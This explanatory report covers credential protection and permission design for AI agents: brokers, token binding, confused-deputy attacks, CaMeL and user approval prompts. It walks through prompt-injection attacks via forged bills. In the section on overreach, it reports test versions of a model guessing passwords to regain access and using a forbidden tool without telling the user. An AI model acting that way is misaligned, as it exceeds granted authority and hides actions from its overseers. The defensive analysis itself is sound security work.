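On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their employer. In two experiments, they ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox where agents' code runs. They wrote down what each probe should find before running it. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, where developers store code, and the other used a connection to FRED, an economic data service.

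The most important probe checked that the vault worked. Code that contained no key requested the current account name from GitHub and received one, so the vault had added the key to the request in transit. This check was needed because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other tests.

The remaining probes looked for the key in places where it might appear. The researchers found nothing resembling a key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and no credential files in 12 common locations. They sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no key came back. A request to OpenAI's interface failed because it carried no credential, even with the GitHub connection attached. Two addresses where programs on rented cloud servers can often get credentials did not respond within six seconds.

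All 16 probes passed, even though the test call to FRED failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The key did not leak, and Kenney and colleagues scored security separately from function. A user who runs into such a setup error may well paste the key into the chat to finish the task.

The experiments are a vendor's check that its product works as designed. They covered one version of one product, with one to five probes in each of seven areas. The probes were ordinary code, and no attacker tried to manipulate a model. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge these limits and list several untested cases, including redirects. In a redirect, a server answers a request by sending the caller to another address. If the vault followed a redirect from the bank to an attacker's server and kept the token attached, the fixed host would no longer protect the token. They also did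 not test what happens when an attacker takes over the permitted service.

The paper also estimates how much a vault reduces eight threats. It scores each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements about a product their employer sells, so the low scores deserve less weight than the high ones.

| Threat | Score without a vault | Score with a vault |
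|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Someone replays a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Injected text redirects the agent | 25 | 12 |
| Connection has more permissions than it needs | 20 | 15 |

The vault barely helps with excessive permissions because a token that can delete files can still delete them when the vault attaches it to a request. It also doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent misuse its connection to the host the token is meant for. Kenney and colleagues conclude that a deployment still needs narrow permissions, ordinary code that checks each action, human approval for steps such as transfers and deletions, logs without secrets, and regular key replacement.

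*SUDP* (2026) proposes a stricter broker, which it calls a custodian. The user signs a description of one operation, and the custodian uses the secret only for that operation. In the electricity example, the user would approve a payment of 84 euros to a particular account, and the agent could not use the approval for anything else. The bank would not have to change its systems, because it would receive an ordinary request with an ordinary credential.

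### Tokens that work only for their holder

The secrets in a vault are usually bearer tokens, as *Agent Authenticator* points out, so anyone who copies one from the vault, from the service's logs or in transit between them can use it. Destination binding controls where a token goes, and holder binding prevents anyone but the intended holder from using it.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one way to do this. DPoP uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

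1. The software around the assistant creates a key pair and keeps the private key, ideally in hardware that will not export it.
2. When it requests a token, it attaches a short signed statement, called a proof, which contains the public key. The authorization server ties the token to that key, for example by writing the key's fingerprint into the token.
3. For every request to the bank, the software signs a new proof. It contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
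4. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the key is the one tied to the token, and makes sure that the proof is recent and names the bank's own address. It can also store the unique numbers and refuse any it has already seen.

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot complete the third step. A malicious mail server that receives a token and a proof cannot use them at the bank either, because the proof contains the mail server's address. Audience checks are meant to stop the same attack, but Fett and colleagues say these checks have proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

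The proof does not cover the body of the request, where a payment order would typically put the payee and the amount. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect those. An attacker who briefly controls the software could also sign proofs with future dates to use later elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them on another computer, outside the bank's audit controls. The bank can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the bank has chosen.

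Mutual TLS uses the encrypted connection instead of a separate proof. TLS is the protocol behind https, and normally only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the assistant's software also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how to tie the token to that certificate. The bank must reject the request if the certificate on the connection differs from the one tied to the token.

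This gives stronger protection than DPoP, since the proof of possession is tied to one connection and nobody can replay it on another. It is also harder to introduce, because the bank has to decide whether to ask for a certificate while the connection is opening, before it has seen any token. The bank therefore usually has to require certificates for everything on a given address, or run a second address for programs that have them.

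Short token lifetimes require no keys. If a token lasts five minutes, a copy that turns up in a log the following week is worthless. A thief has to use the token before it expires, but software can act very quickly, as the test on the CoralOS platform showed. A short lifetime also achieves little if the thief can copy the refresh token or API key that the agent uses to get new tokens.

| What the thief does | Broker with a fixed host | DPoP or mutual TLS | Short lifetime |
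|---|---|---|---|
| Lures the agent to a fake site | Attaches no credential | The site receives a token it cannot use | Limits how long the token works |
| Finds an old copy in a log or chat | Keeps most such copies from arising | Makes the copy useless without the key | The copy has probably expired |
| Runs a tool server and reuses the tokens it receives | No help, since the server is a permitted host | Stops reuse at other services | Limits how long reuse works |
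| Runs code on the agent's machine | Protects the key, but the code may send requests through the broker | Protects a key in hardware, but the code may sign with it | Little help while the agent renews its tokens |

Fett and colleagues state the limit shown in the last row. An attacker who can run code inside the client can create valid proofs as long as the client is online, even if the private key never leaves its hardware. The attacker loses this ability once the owner removes the code.

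None of these methods protects a password, because the user's password works for anyone who types it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes giving agents something closer to a passkey. A separate program would hold a different key for each service in secure hardware and sign requests for the agent. The software that runs the agent would read the service's address from the live connection, as a browser does, so the model could ask for a payment but not choose which address the signature covers. The signing program would sign only for agents it had started, which would make it harder for other code on the machine to use the keys.

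The design has not yet been implemented, and a service would have to accept such signatures or connect through a standard that can carry them. For services that support none of these standards, *Agent Authenticator* proposes a broker that obtains an ordinary token and keeps it from the model.

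## Misusing valid authority: the confused deputy

The attacker behind the forged bill can get his money without stealing the bank token if the assistant orders the payment for him. This works even if a broker holds the token, sends it only to the bank and proves with every request that it is the rightful holder. The assistant is then a confused deputy. In this problem, which is older than language models, someone who lacks authority gets a program to use its own legitimate authority for them.

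### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file in its own directory. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a "home files license" so it could write to files in SYSX.

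The billing records, `(SYSX)BILL`, were in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler asked to open the file for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could not refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse files in SYSX, because the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have been entitled to write there. A special rule for the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files. The code for debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when the compiler received the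 licence.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". The user who ran it lent it the right to write the debugging file, and the licence gave it the right to write the statistics. The compiler could not tell the operating system which right to apply. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, so that the compiler could ask to open the debugging file with only the user's rights. If the user had named the billing file instead, the request would fail, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access.

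### Ambient authority at the bank

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority. A program uses ambient authority when it can perform a permitted action just by naming an object and an operation. The permission comes from the program's identity or role, and the request does not show whom the program is acting for.

The assistant's access to the bank works the same way. The model writes an account number and an amount, the host adds the token, and the bank receives a token that permits payments. The request looks the same whether the account number came from the user or a stranger. Using a broker doesn't change this, because the model still only has to specify the payment.

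| | Tymshare | The electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The assistant |
| Its authority | A licence to write in SYSX | A token that permits payments |
| Who lacks that authority | The user who names the billing file | The sender of the forged bill |
| What that person supplies | A file name | An account number |
| What the check covers | Whether the compiler has the licence | Whether the token is valid and permits payments |

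Tymshare's command for choosing an authority would not help the assistant much. The compiler wrote its two files at different points in its code, so a programmer could assign the user's rights to one write and the licence to the other. The assistant has a single payment tool, and a model fills in the account number. To choose the right authority, the model would have to identify whose instructions it is following, and the attack has already caused it to get that wrong.

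### The argument by premises

The case that valid credentials do not prevent misuse can be set out in five steps.

1. The bank checks the token and its scope, and has no record of what the user wanted.
2. The model chooses the operation, the payee and the amount.
3. Text in the model's context can change that choice, whoever wrote the text.
4. Some of the text comes from people with no authority over the account.
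5. The bank can therefore carry out a payment that nobody with authority over the account wanted.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on the premises, and designers can weaken most of them.

A bank could refuse to pay accounts that the customer has never paid before, or insist on tokens that name a payee. A system can easily lose such limits when it issues a credential, as Zhou and Zhang show with an example about email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records both the content and the recipient correctly, but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service correctly validates this credential and would deliver anything to anyone, and checking more carefully that the credential is genuine cannot restore the missing limits.

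Limits on a single payment can also fail when the agent tries again. Suppose the connection to the bank drops just after the assistant sends the order, and it cannot tell whether the payment went through. A service can recognise a repeated order if both attempts carry the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan after a timeout and change the details, split the request or switch tools. The second attempt then no longer matches the first, and the bank may pay the bill twice. This can happen without an attacker and without any deceptive text in the agent's context.

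The developer decides how much the model can choose. A developer could let the model pick only a name from the user's list of saved payees and have ordinary code fill in the account number. The attacker could then not put his own account number into the payment, though he could still inflate the amount. The assistant would also need the user's help to pay a company for the first time.

Keeping out text from people without authority is much harder, because the task depends on some of that text. The real utility company can ask for money but has no authority to order a payment from the user's account, yet the user wants the assistant to take the amount from the company's email. An assistant that ignored everyone except the user would be safe from the forged bill, but it also couldn't pay the real one.

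Zhou and Zhang therefore separate information that helps an agent choose within a permission from information that would extend the permission. If the user has allowed a report to go to a partner company's contact, a trusted directory may identify that contact as Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would be a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to approve. Restricting the form of the answer doesn't help. If a workflow lets a source reply only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft may leave the company, one unauthorised "yes" is enough to release it.

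This distinction is useful for designing rules, but the forged bill doesn't fall clearly on either side of it. A new account number can appear as an ordinary fact on a bill, and real companies sometimes change banks. Someone has to decide in advance which sources may determine who gets paid. For instance, an email might be enough to set the amount but not the account.

### How often injected text succeeds

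Developers' own tests give the best measure of how easily text can change a model's choice, and attack success rates in them have fallen quickly. In late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, respectively. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets resisted the attack however often the attacker tried.

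Agents that operate a graphical interface did worse. VentureBeat reports that in test results for Claude Opus 4.6 published in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by July 2026, attackers given 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with browser agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. In October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).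 Its 99.99% score for direct attacks matters less here because the attacker writes to the mailbox, not to the assistant.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for whatever works instead of sampling at random.

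Recent models differ greatly in how easily attackers can deceive them. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes results without the additional safeguards that the company applies in its products. With extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of cases against Opus 5, 31.5% against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. A more capable model is therefore not always harder to deceive. Without extended thinking, the success rate against Opus 4.8 fell to 17.8%, while the rates against Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 changed little.

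The software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. In an earlier test with browser agents, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

Outside text can still change the model's choice, but much less often than a year ago. These rates may understate the risk from the forged electricity bill, because injection tests measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, and the bill needs none. It can be a well-made bill with the attacker's account number on it, and an assistant that pays it is doing what the user asked. Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all injections in Anthropic's test, but when users asked it to log in, it gave account data to about a fifth of the phishing pages in CredLeakBench.

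### People pay forged bills too

Fraudsters have long tricked bookkeepers with invoices that list a false account number, and banks make the payments the bookkeepers order without questioning them. The five steps above would also describe this fraud if "employee" replaced "model". If companies can accept that risk, it isn't obvious why agents should need anything new.

The main difference is scale. A fraudster who has deceived one bookkeeper must start again with the next, who has different habits and doubts. Thousands of households may use the same model, however, and an attacker with access to it can test wordings in private until one works. He can then email its users at almost no cost. If Gray Swan's attacks are a fair guide to his, sending 15 versions of the email to each of 10,000 users would succeed with 2.0% of them, producing about 200 payments.

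An assistant may also act within seconds of the email's arrival, before the user has seen it. A person who pays bills on Friday afternoons leaves the real company, or a suspicious colleague, a few days to notice a problem. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 that allowed injected text to extract data without any action by the user.

The assistant also has less context than a bookkeeper, who may remember that the utility company has had the same account for years, or may phone to check. The assistant has only the information that the host gives its model. This disadvantage is the easiest to remove, and removing it could even give the assistant an advantage, because software can compare the account number with the last twelve bills every time, which people rarely do. Scale and speed are harder to remove because they are also the reasons for using an agent.

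### Capabilities and the choice of payee

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to write to the billing records would have no capability for them to give, and typing the file's name would have no effect. The compiler also wouldn't need to declare whose authority it was using, because the capability it used would determine that.

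A similar approach could work for the electricity bill. The bank could issue a token that permits payments only to the utility company's account, up to 100 euros a month, and the user could give the assistant this token instead of a general one. Even if the assistant then treated the forged bill as genuine, it could not pay the attacker's account listed in the email.

The protection weakens as the assistant holds more of these tokens. If it has one for the utility company, one for the landlord and one for a friend, a misleading email can still cause it to pay the wrong one. In Hardy's design, the user chooses the file by handing over the capability, and fixed code uses it in the right place. With an agent, the model chooses which capability to use. Capabilities keep the attacker's own account out of reach, but they do not ensure that the model chooses correctly.

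New payees are a bigger difficulty, because someone has to turn the account number into a capability before the first payment. If the assistant is allowed to do this with a number it read in an email, an attacker who sent the email obtains a valid capability for his own account. The user or the bank has to create the capability instead, using a source that the attacker cannot write to.

The assistant must also give up its old permissions. Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system based entirely on capabilities, so the warning also served the company's interests. But it applies here, because an assistant that holds a token for the utility company but keeps its general payments token is no safer than before.

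### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, tackles the choice itself by preventing untrusted text from deciding which actions an agent takes. It treats the language model as a black box and adds a layer of ordinary software around it. For the electricity bill, it could work like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
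2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and extracts the amount and the account number.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values depend on it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy, and allows the call or blocks it.

The plan might be no longer than this:

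```
bill = find_email("electricity bill")
amount, account = extract(bill, "amount and account number")
pay(account, amount)
```

If the email tells the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the assistant does not do so, because the planning model never reads the email and the program contains no step for forwarding mail. The second model may well try to follow the instruction, but it can only return an amount and an account number.

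The account number remains a problem. The program already contains a payment, so the attacker only has to supply the account number, without adding a step. Separating the plan from the data cannot prevent this. The policy check can, for example by requiring that the account number come from the user or from the bank's list of saved payees. This rule would stop the forged bill, but it would also stop the first genuine bill from a new company, because the interpreter's records show that both account numbers came from an email.

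At that point, someone must make an exception. Zhou and Zhang use the term endorsement for a rule that lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. The user might endorse the account number after comparing it with a paper bill. The design thus lets a person see and make a decision that the model would otherwise make out of sight, which is an improvement if the person actually compares the numbers.

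CaMeL can make finer distinctions than a sandbox, which controls what a program may reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up about using the design in companies, observes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, injected text can still get an agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from and still allow others.

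In return, developers have to write policies for every tool that matters. The planner also has to write the plan without seeing the mailbox. If the mailbox holds two bills, or the email only links to a bill on a website, the three-line program above fails, and a planner that read the email to repair it would be exposed to the attacker's text again. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the choice of Python. Values can change type while a program runs, errors can redirect it, and a program can inspect and alter itself. These features make a plan hard to analyse before it runs and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper favours a purpose-built language that allows such checks in advance.

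Zhou and Zhang describe several later systems. Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout the agent's loop. multi-CaMeL extends the separation to several agents. If the assistant passes the bill to a bills agent, the user's instruction and the email's contents travel through separate channels, so the second agent's planner does not read the email as an instruction. After a call is blocked, APPA lets the agent continue along isolated branches under a recovery policy. LLMbda is a formal model of how labels spread through conversations and generated code. Its computer-checked proofs establish limits on how far protected inputs can affect what an observer sees.

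All of these depend on accurate labels. If the software labels an email "from the utility company" because that name appears in the sender field, an attacker can get the same label by typing the name there. The interpreter will then apply its policy correctly, but using a false label.

### Overreach without deception

An agent can also misuse a valid credential when nobody has deceived it. Suppose the assistant can't pay a bill because its bank token has expired. While looking for the cause, it opens a settings file, finds a token that belongs to the user's partner, and uses it to pay the bill from the partner's account. The bill is genuine, the user wanted it paid, and no text in the context asked for anything improper, but nobody gave the assistant authority to use the partner's token.

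Anthropic found rare behaviour of this kind when it monitored internal use and testing of Opus 5. In one evaluation, a version saved partway through training was accidentally logged out of a service. It tried common passwords and eventually found another way in that someone had left open. In another case, a nearly finished version reasoned that a rule against fetching a website with a command-line program could not be meant to apply, so it used the program and did not tell the user. Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions occurred in less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which at a million outputs a day could still mean up to a hundred attempts.

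The same system card suggests that deception and overreach are separate problems, and that training a model to resist injected instructions does not teach it to accept limits on how it helps its user. Opus 5 was far harder to deceive with injected text than Opus 4.8, yet it ignored explicit constraints about as often. It also circumvented restrictions about as often as Mythos 5, although injections succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. More recent results on overreach are better. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

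Defences against injection do little about overreach. A filter finds no hidden instructions in the email, and the account number passes a policy on its origin because the number is right. Giving the assistant a narrow token doesn't help either once it has picked up somebody else's broader one. Keeping spare credentials out of the assistant's reach would help, as would tying the partner's token to a key that the assistant doesn't have. Without such measures, the bank records the payment as the partner's own, and neither partner may think to check because the utility company has been paid.

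## From a user's instruction to a permission

The instruction "pay the electricity bill that came by email" contains no payee, amount or date, so the assistant has to fill these in before the bank can act. This makes it hard to say what the user has permitted, although it clearly excludes using a partner's bank account.

### Expressed, inferred and authorised intent

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of a user's intent. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is a program's interpretation of that request. Authorised intent is the part of the interpretation that the existing access rules permit. No service can observe what the user actually wants, which is distinct from all three.

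Suppose the usual bill is 84 euros, the assistant's token permits payments of up to 200 euros, and the bank has no rule about payees. Three slightly unusual bills would then be handled as follows.

| What arrives | Expressed intent | Inferred intent | Authorised intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill for 168 euros, twice the usual amount | Pay the bill | Pay 168 euros | Pay 168 euros |
| A bill for 84 euros with a new account number | Pay the bill | Pay 84 euros to the new account | Pay 84 euros to the new account |
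| A bill for 84 euros, then an email adding a late fee of 5 euros | Pay the bill | Pay 84 euros, or perhaps 89 | Whichever amount the assistant inferred |

The bank limits the agent to what the token permits, but it doesn't check whether the agent interpreted the user's instruction correctly. So the payment to the new account counts as authorised even if the account belongs to an attacker.

Stricter bank rules would change the last column but wouldn't settle what the user meant. A 100-euro limit blocks the doubled bill whether the meter was misread or the winter was cold. A rule allowing payments only to saved payees blocks the payment to the new account even if the company really has changed banks.

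Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a much stricter reading of the instruction, used in an automated check on the company's coding agent. The check has to distinguish actions the user authorised from those that merely serve the user's goal, and it treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

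By that standard, an assistant that copies an account number from an email has chosen the payee itself, whether the bill is ordinary or one of the three unusual ones. The strict reading protects the user from the forged bill, but it requires the user to confirm every payment.

### Writing the limits into a certificate

Zhu and Wang try to turn the user's request into limits that a server can enforce. Before the agent acts, a gateway (a server between the agent and its tools) writes a short-lived "intent certificate". The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the resources those actions may touch, the maximum size of their effect and the time the permission expires. The gateway then hides tools that are unnecessary for the request and compares each proposed call with the certificate.

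If the user's instruction is "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate permits one draft entry with roughly that amount, so a call with the amount 2350 fails.

The certificate may draw only on the user's own message. Emails, attachments and tool results can inform the agent's plans but cannot add permissions. This rule keeps both the attacker's account number and the real company's out of the certificate, because the user typed neither. Zhu and Wang handle such requests in two steps. A first certificate lets the agent find the relevant item and show it to the user. The gateway issues a second one for the consequential action only after the user has confirmed the target. On this reading, "pay the electricity bill" at first authorises the assistant only to find the bill.

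A precise certificate can also be too narrow. If the user confirms a payment of 84 euros and a late fee raises the bill to 89 euros an hour later, the gateway blocks payment of the new amount, though most people would rather pay the extra 5 euros than receive another reminder.

The certificate can only remove permissions. In the paper's notation,

P_session(u) ≼ P_static(a),

where u is the user's request, a is the application, and ≼ means "no more permissive than". This holds however badly a model interprets the request, because the ordinary access rules still apply to every call. But a certificate that permits any payment to anyone also satisfies it, as long as the token does. Keeping the agent within the request requires a certificate that matches the request, and nothing in the formula ensures that.

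Models are better at identifying the action a user wants than the limits on it. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models interpret 55 requests each. The models identified the right kind of action, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases. They got the limits on resources right in only 18% to 58%, and for a payment, such details matter more than the kind of action.

A second experiment sent the models' certificates and tool calls through a working gateway in 306 trials. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway accepted 40 drafts that exceeded the user's request. In 24 of these drafts, the contents of a new entry, typically the amount, went beyond the request, and in 15 of those 24 the certificate contained no enforceable limit.

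None of the 40 excessive drafts led to a completed action, but this is only partly reassuring because the gateway did not directly complete any of the 108 harmless tasks either. It turned 36 of them into drafts for a person to review, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed call. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the recorded trials with stricter limits, all 40 excessive drafts disappeared, but the useful drafts fell from 36 to 15. They wrote both the tasks and the correct answers themselves. Stronger models would probably do better, but any request that leaves the details open would still involve a trade-off between preventing excessive drafts and keeping useful ones.

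### Plain-language permissions

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed that a user who instructs an agent also describe in ordinary language what it may do. A model would then translate the description into rules for conventional software to enforce.

1. The user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders.
2. A model turns this into a structured policy. It lists the project's directories and explicitly denies access to one named "financials2023".
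3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can reach. They would base enforcement on resources, because software can list directories, accounts and web addresses, while a task such as "draft a financial report" has no clear limits. Even a tricked model cannot open a folder that the rules block. For the household assistant, "pay the household bills" would become a rule about resources, perhaps one that allows payments from the current account to three saved payees, up to 100 euros a month each.

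A permission can fail to match the user's instruction for several reasons. "Household bills" may or may not include a phone contract or the landlord's yearly heating statement, and the model has to decide. A list also doesn't account for anything added after it was written. If someone creates a folder called "financials2024" inside the project, a policy that denies only "financials2023" may let the agent open it. South and colleagues call this problem contextual drift. Users are supposed to catch such errors when they review the policy, but South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle ones, especially as policies grow longer. An attacker who can add text to the translating model's input may also obtain a wider policy than the user described. South and colleagues left testing such translations to future work.

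Later designs have not fully solved this problem. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users control an agent's permissions. Twelve try to save the user effort, and six let the user write rules in natural language. Of those twelve, five enforce the rules without relying on a model's judgement and two state them in a formal language, but none does both.

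### A correct policy and a token that is too broad

Even when an instruction is translated perfectly into a policy, its limits can be lost between one component and the next. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary for Alice, the policy named one document and one recipient, but the token permitted sending any mail, even though every component had applied its own rule correctly.

Zhou and Zhang state what the system should have preserved:

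α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, so that a technical call to a mail server becomes "send this summary to Bob". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls must allow only effects that the user approved. With a general mail token, the controls would allow "send this summary to Bob" but the policy does not permit it, so the condition fails.

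The condition concerns what the controls allow, regardless of what the agent does. An assistant that only sends the summary to Alice has behaved correctly, but the system still violates the condition because the assistant's token would also have let it write to Bob. Observing that an agent behaves well therefore cannot show that its permissions are narrow enough.

A system that refuses to send any mail meets the condition but isn't useful. A system can also meet the condition when the policy itself is wrong. If the user approves a payment to the account in the forged bill, ⟦P⟧ includes paying the attacker.

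If a permission leaves out limits from the user's instruction, something else must enforce them before the action takes effect. The mail service can check the recipient and the document, or a program in front of it can. For the electricity bill, a broker could compare each order with the approved payee and amount before attaching the bank token. This would enforce the limits even with a broad token, provided the assistant had no other route to the bank.

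The comparison also needs an accurate α, which means knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe the data a tool may read, the parties it may send data to and the changes it may make. These need regular updating because a tool's effects can change while its name and inputs stay the same. For example, a payment tool might start sending receipts to an analytics company.

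Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how accurately a model could sort 120 tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, from their names, descriptions and input formats. A user's rule forbidding one of these categories would have missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it and blocked 4% of those that did not. The test used difficult tools on purpose, but none with deliberately misleading descriptions.

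### Different plans for the same bill

So far the policy has been fixed in advance, but the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent carries it out. To pay the utility bill, the assistant could read one email and order the payment, send the whole mailbox to an outside service that extracts bills, or log in to the utility company's website with the user's password.

A designer can trim the mailbox plan until every remaining permission is indispensable, and it will still hand the user's correspondence to another company. Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to consider permissions when choosing a plan. They look for a plan

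π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set of permissions the user has already granted. Among the plans that fit, the agent should weigh how much data each one exposes, what it costs and how much it asks of the user. If no plan fits, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more modest result or ask what the user wants.

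Some plans are hard to rank, because one may read more private data on the user's own computer while another sends a little data to an outsider. The agent may also have to explore before it knows which plans are possible. It can't tell whether the email contains the full bill or only a link until it opens the message. Zhou and Zhang suggest permitting limited exploration first and requiring a separate request for any further access.

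### Two agents and one permitted payment

Dividing the work between agents creates another problem. In an example from the same survey, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Together they buy two items, although each stays within its own limit.

The same could happen with the electricity bill if the assistant asked one agent to handle new bills and another to clear overdue ones. Suppose each agent holds a token for a single payment of 84 euros to the utility company, and both pay the same bill. The company then receives 168 euros, even though each token is narrower than the assistant's own, as attenuation requires. Attenuation limits each token to the permissions of the one it came from, but does not limit the combined permissions of separate branches.

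The agents need a shared record. Before paying, an agent reserves the one permitted payment in that record so the other can't use it. The system must check that the payment is available and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both agents could find it available before either had reserved it.

If the bank does not answer, it is unclear whether the payment went through. Releasing the reservation could lead to a second payment, while keeping it indefinitely could leave the bill unpaid. Revoking the permission stops a retry but does not show what happened to the first order. Someone has to ask the bank. Zhou and Zhang would keep a record of the order and treat the money as possibly spent until the bank answers.

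### Asking the user through another channel

An agent could avoid most of these difficulties by asking the user before it moves any money. The user could settle the payee, the amount and the late fee in one reply, and might notice if the agent asked again about a bill they had just approved.

The question should reach the user through a channel that the assistant does not control, which security engineers call out-of-band approval. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the protocol for approval by phone, could handle the electricity bill like this:

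1. The assistant's software asks the bank's authorization server for permission to make the payment and identifies the user. It can add a short message.
2. The server returns a reference number and sends a request to the user's phone.
3. The user reads the request in the bank's app and approves or refuses it there.
4. Meanwhile, the assistant's software asks the server for the result at intervals or waits for a notification. It receives a token only if the user has approved.

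The assistant cannot fake the approval, but it may influence what the user reads. The short message comes from the assistant's side, so a manipulated assistant could write "electricity, as usual" above a payment to the attacker. The bank should therefore show the payee and amount from the order it will carry out, and the resulting token should permit only that order. If the user approves 84 euros for the utility company and the server issues a general payments token, it repeats the mistake from the email to Alice.

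Even if CIBA could keep pace with agents, which Otsuka and colleagues doubt, the user's attention may give out much sooner than the protocol.

### How carefully people read prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93%. Most of the commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people tire of reading them.

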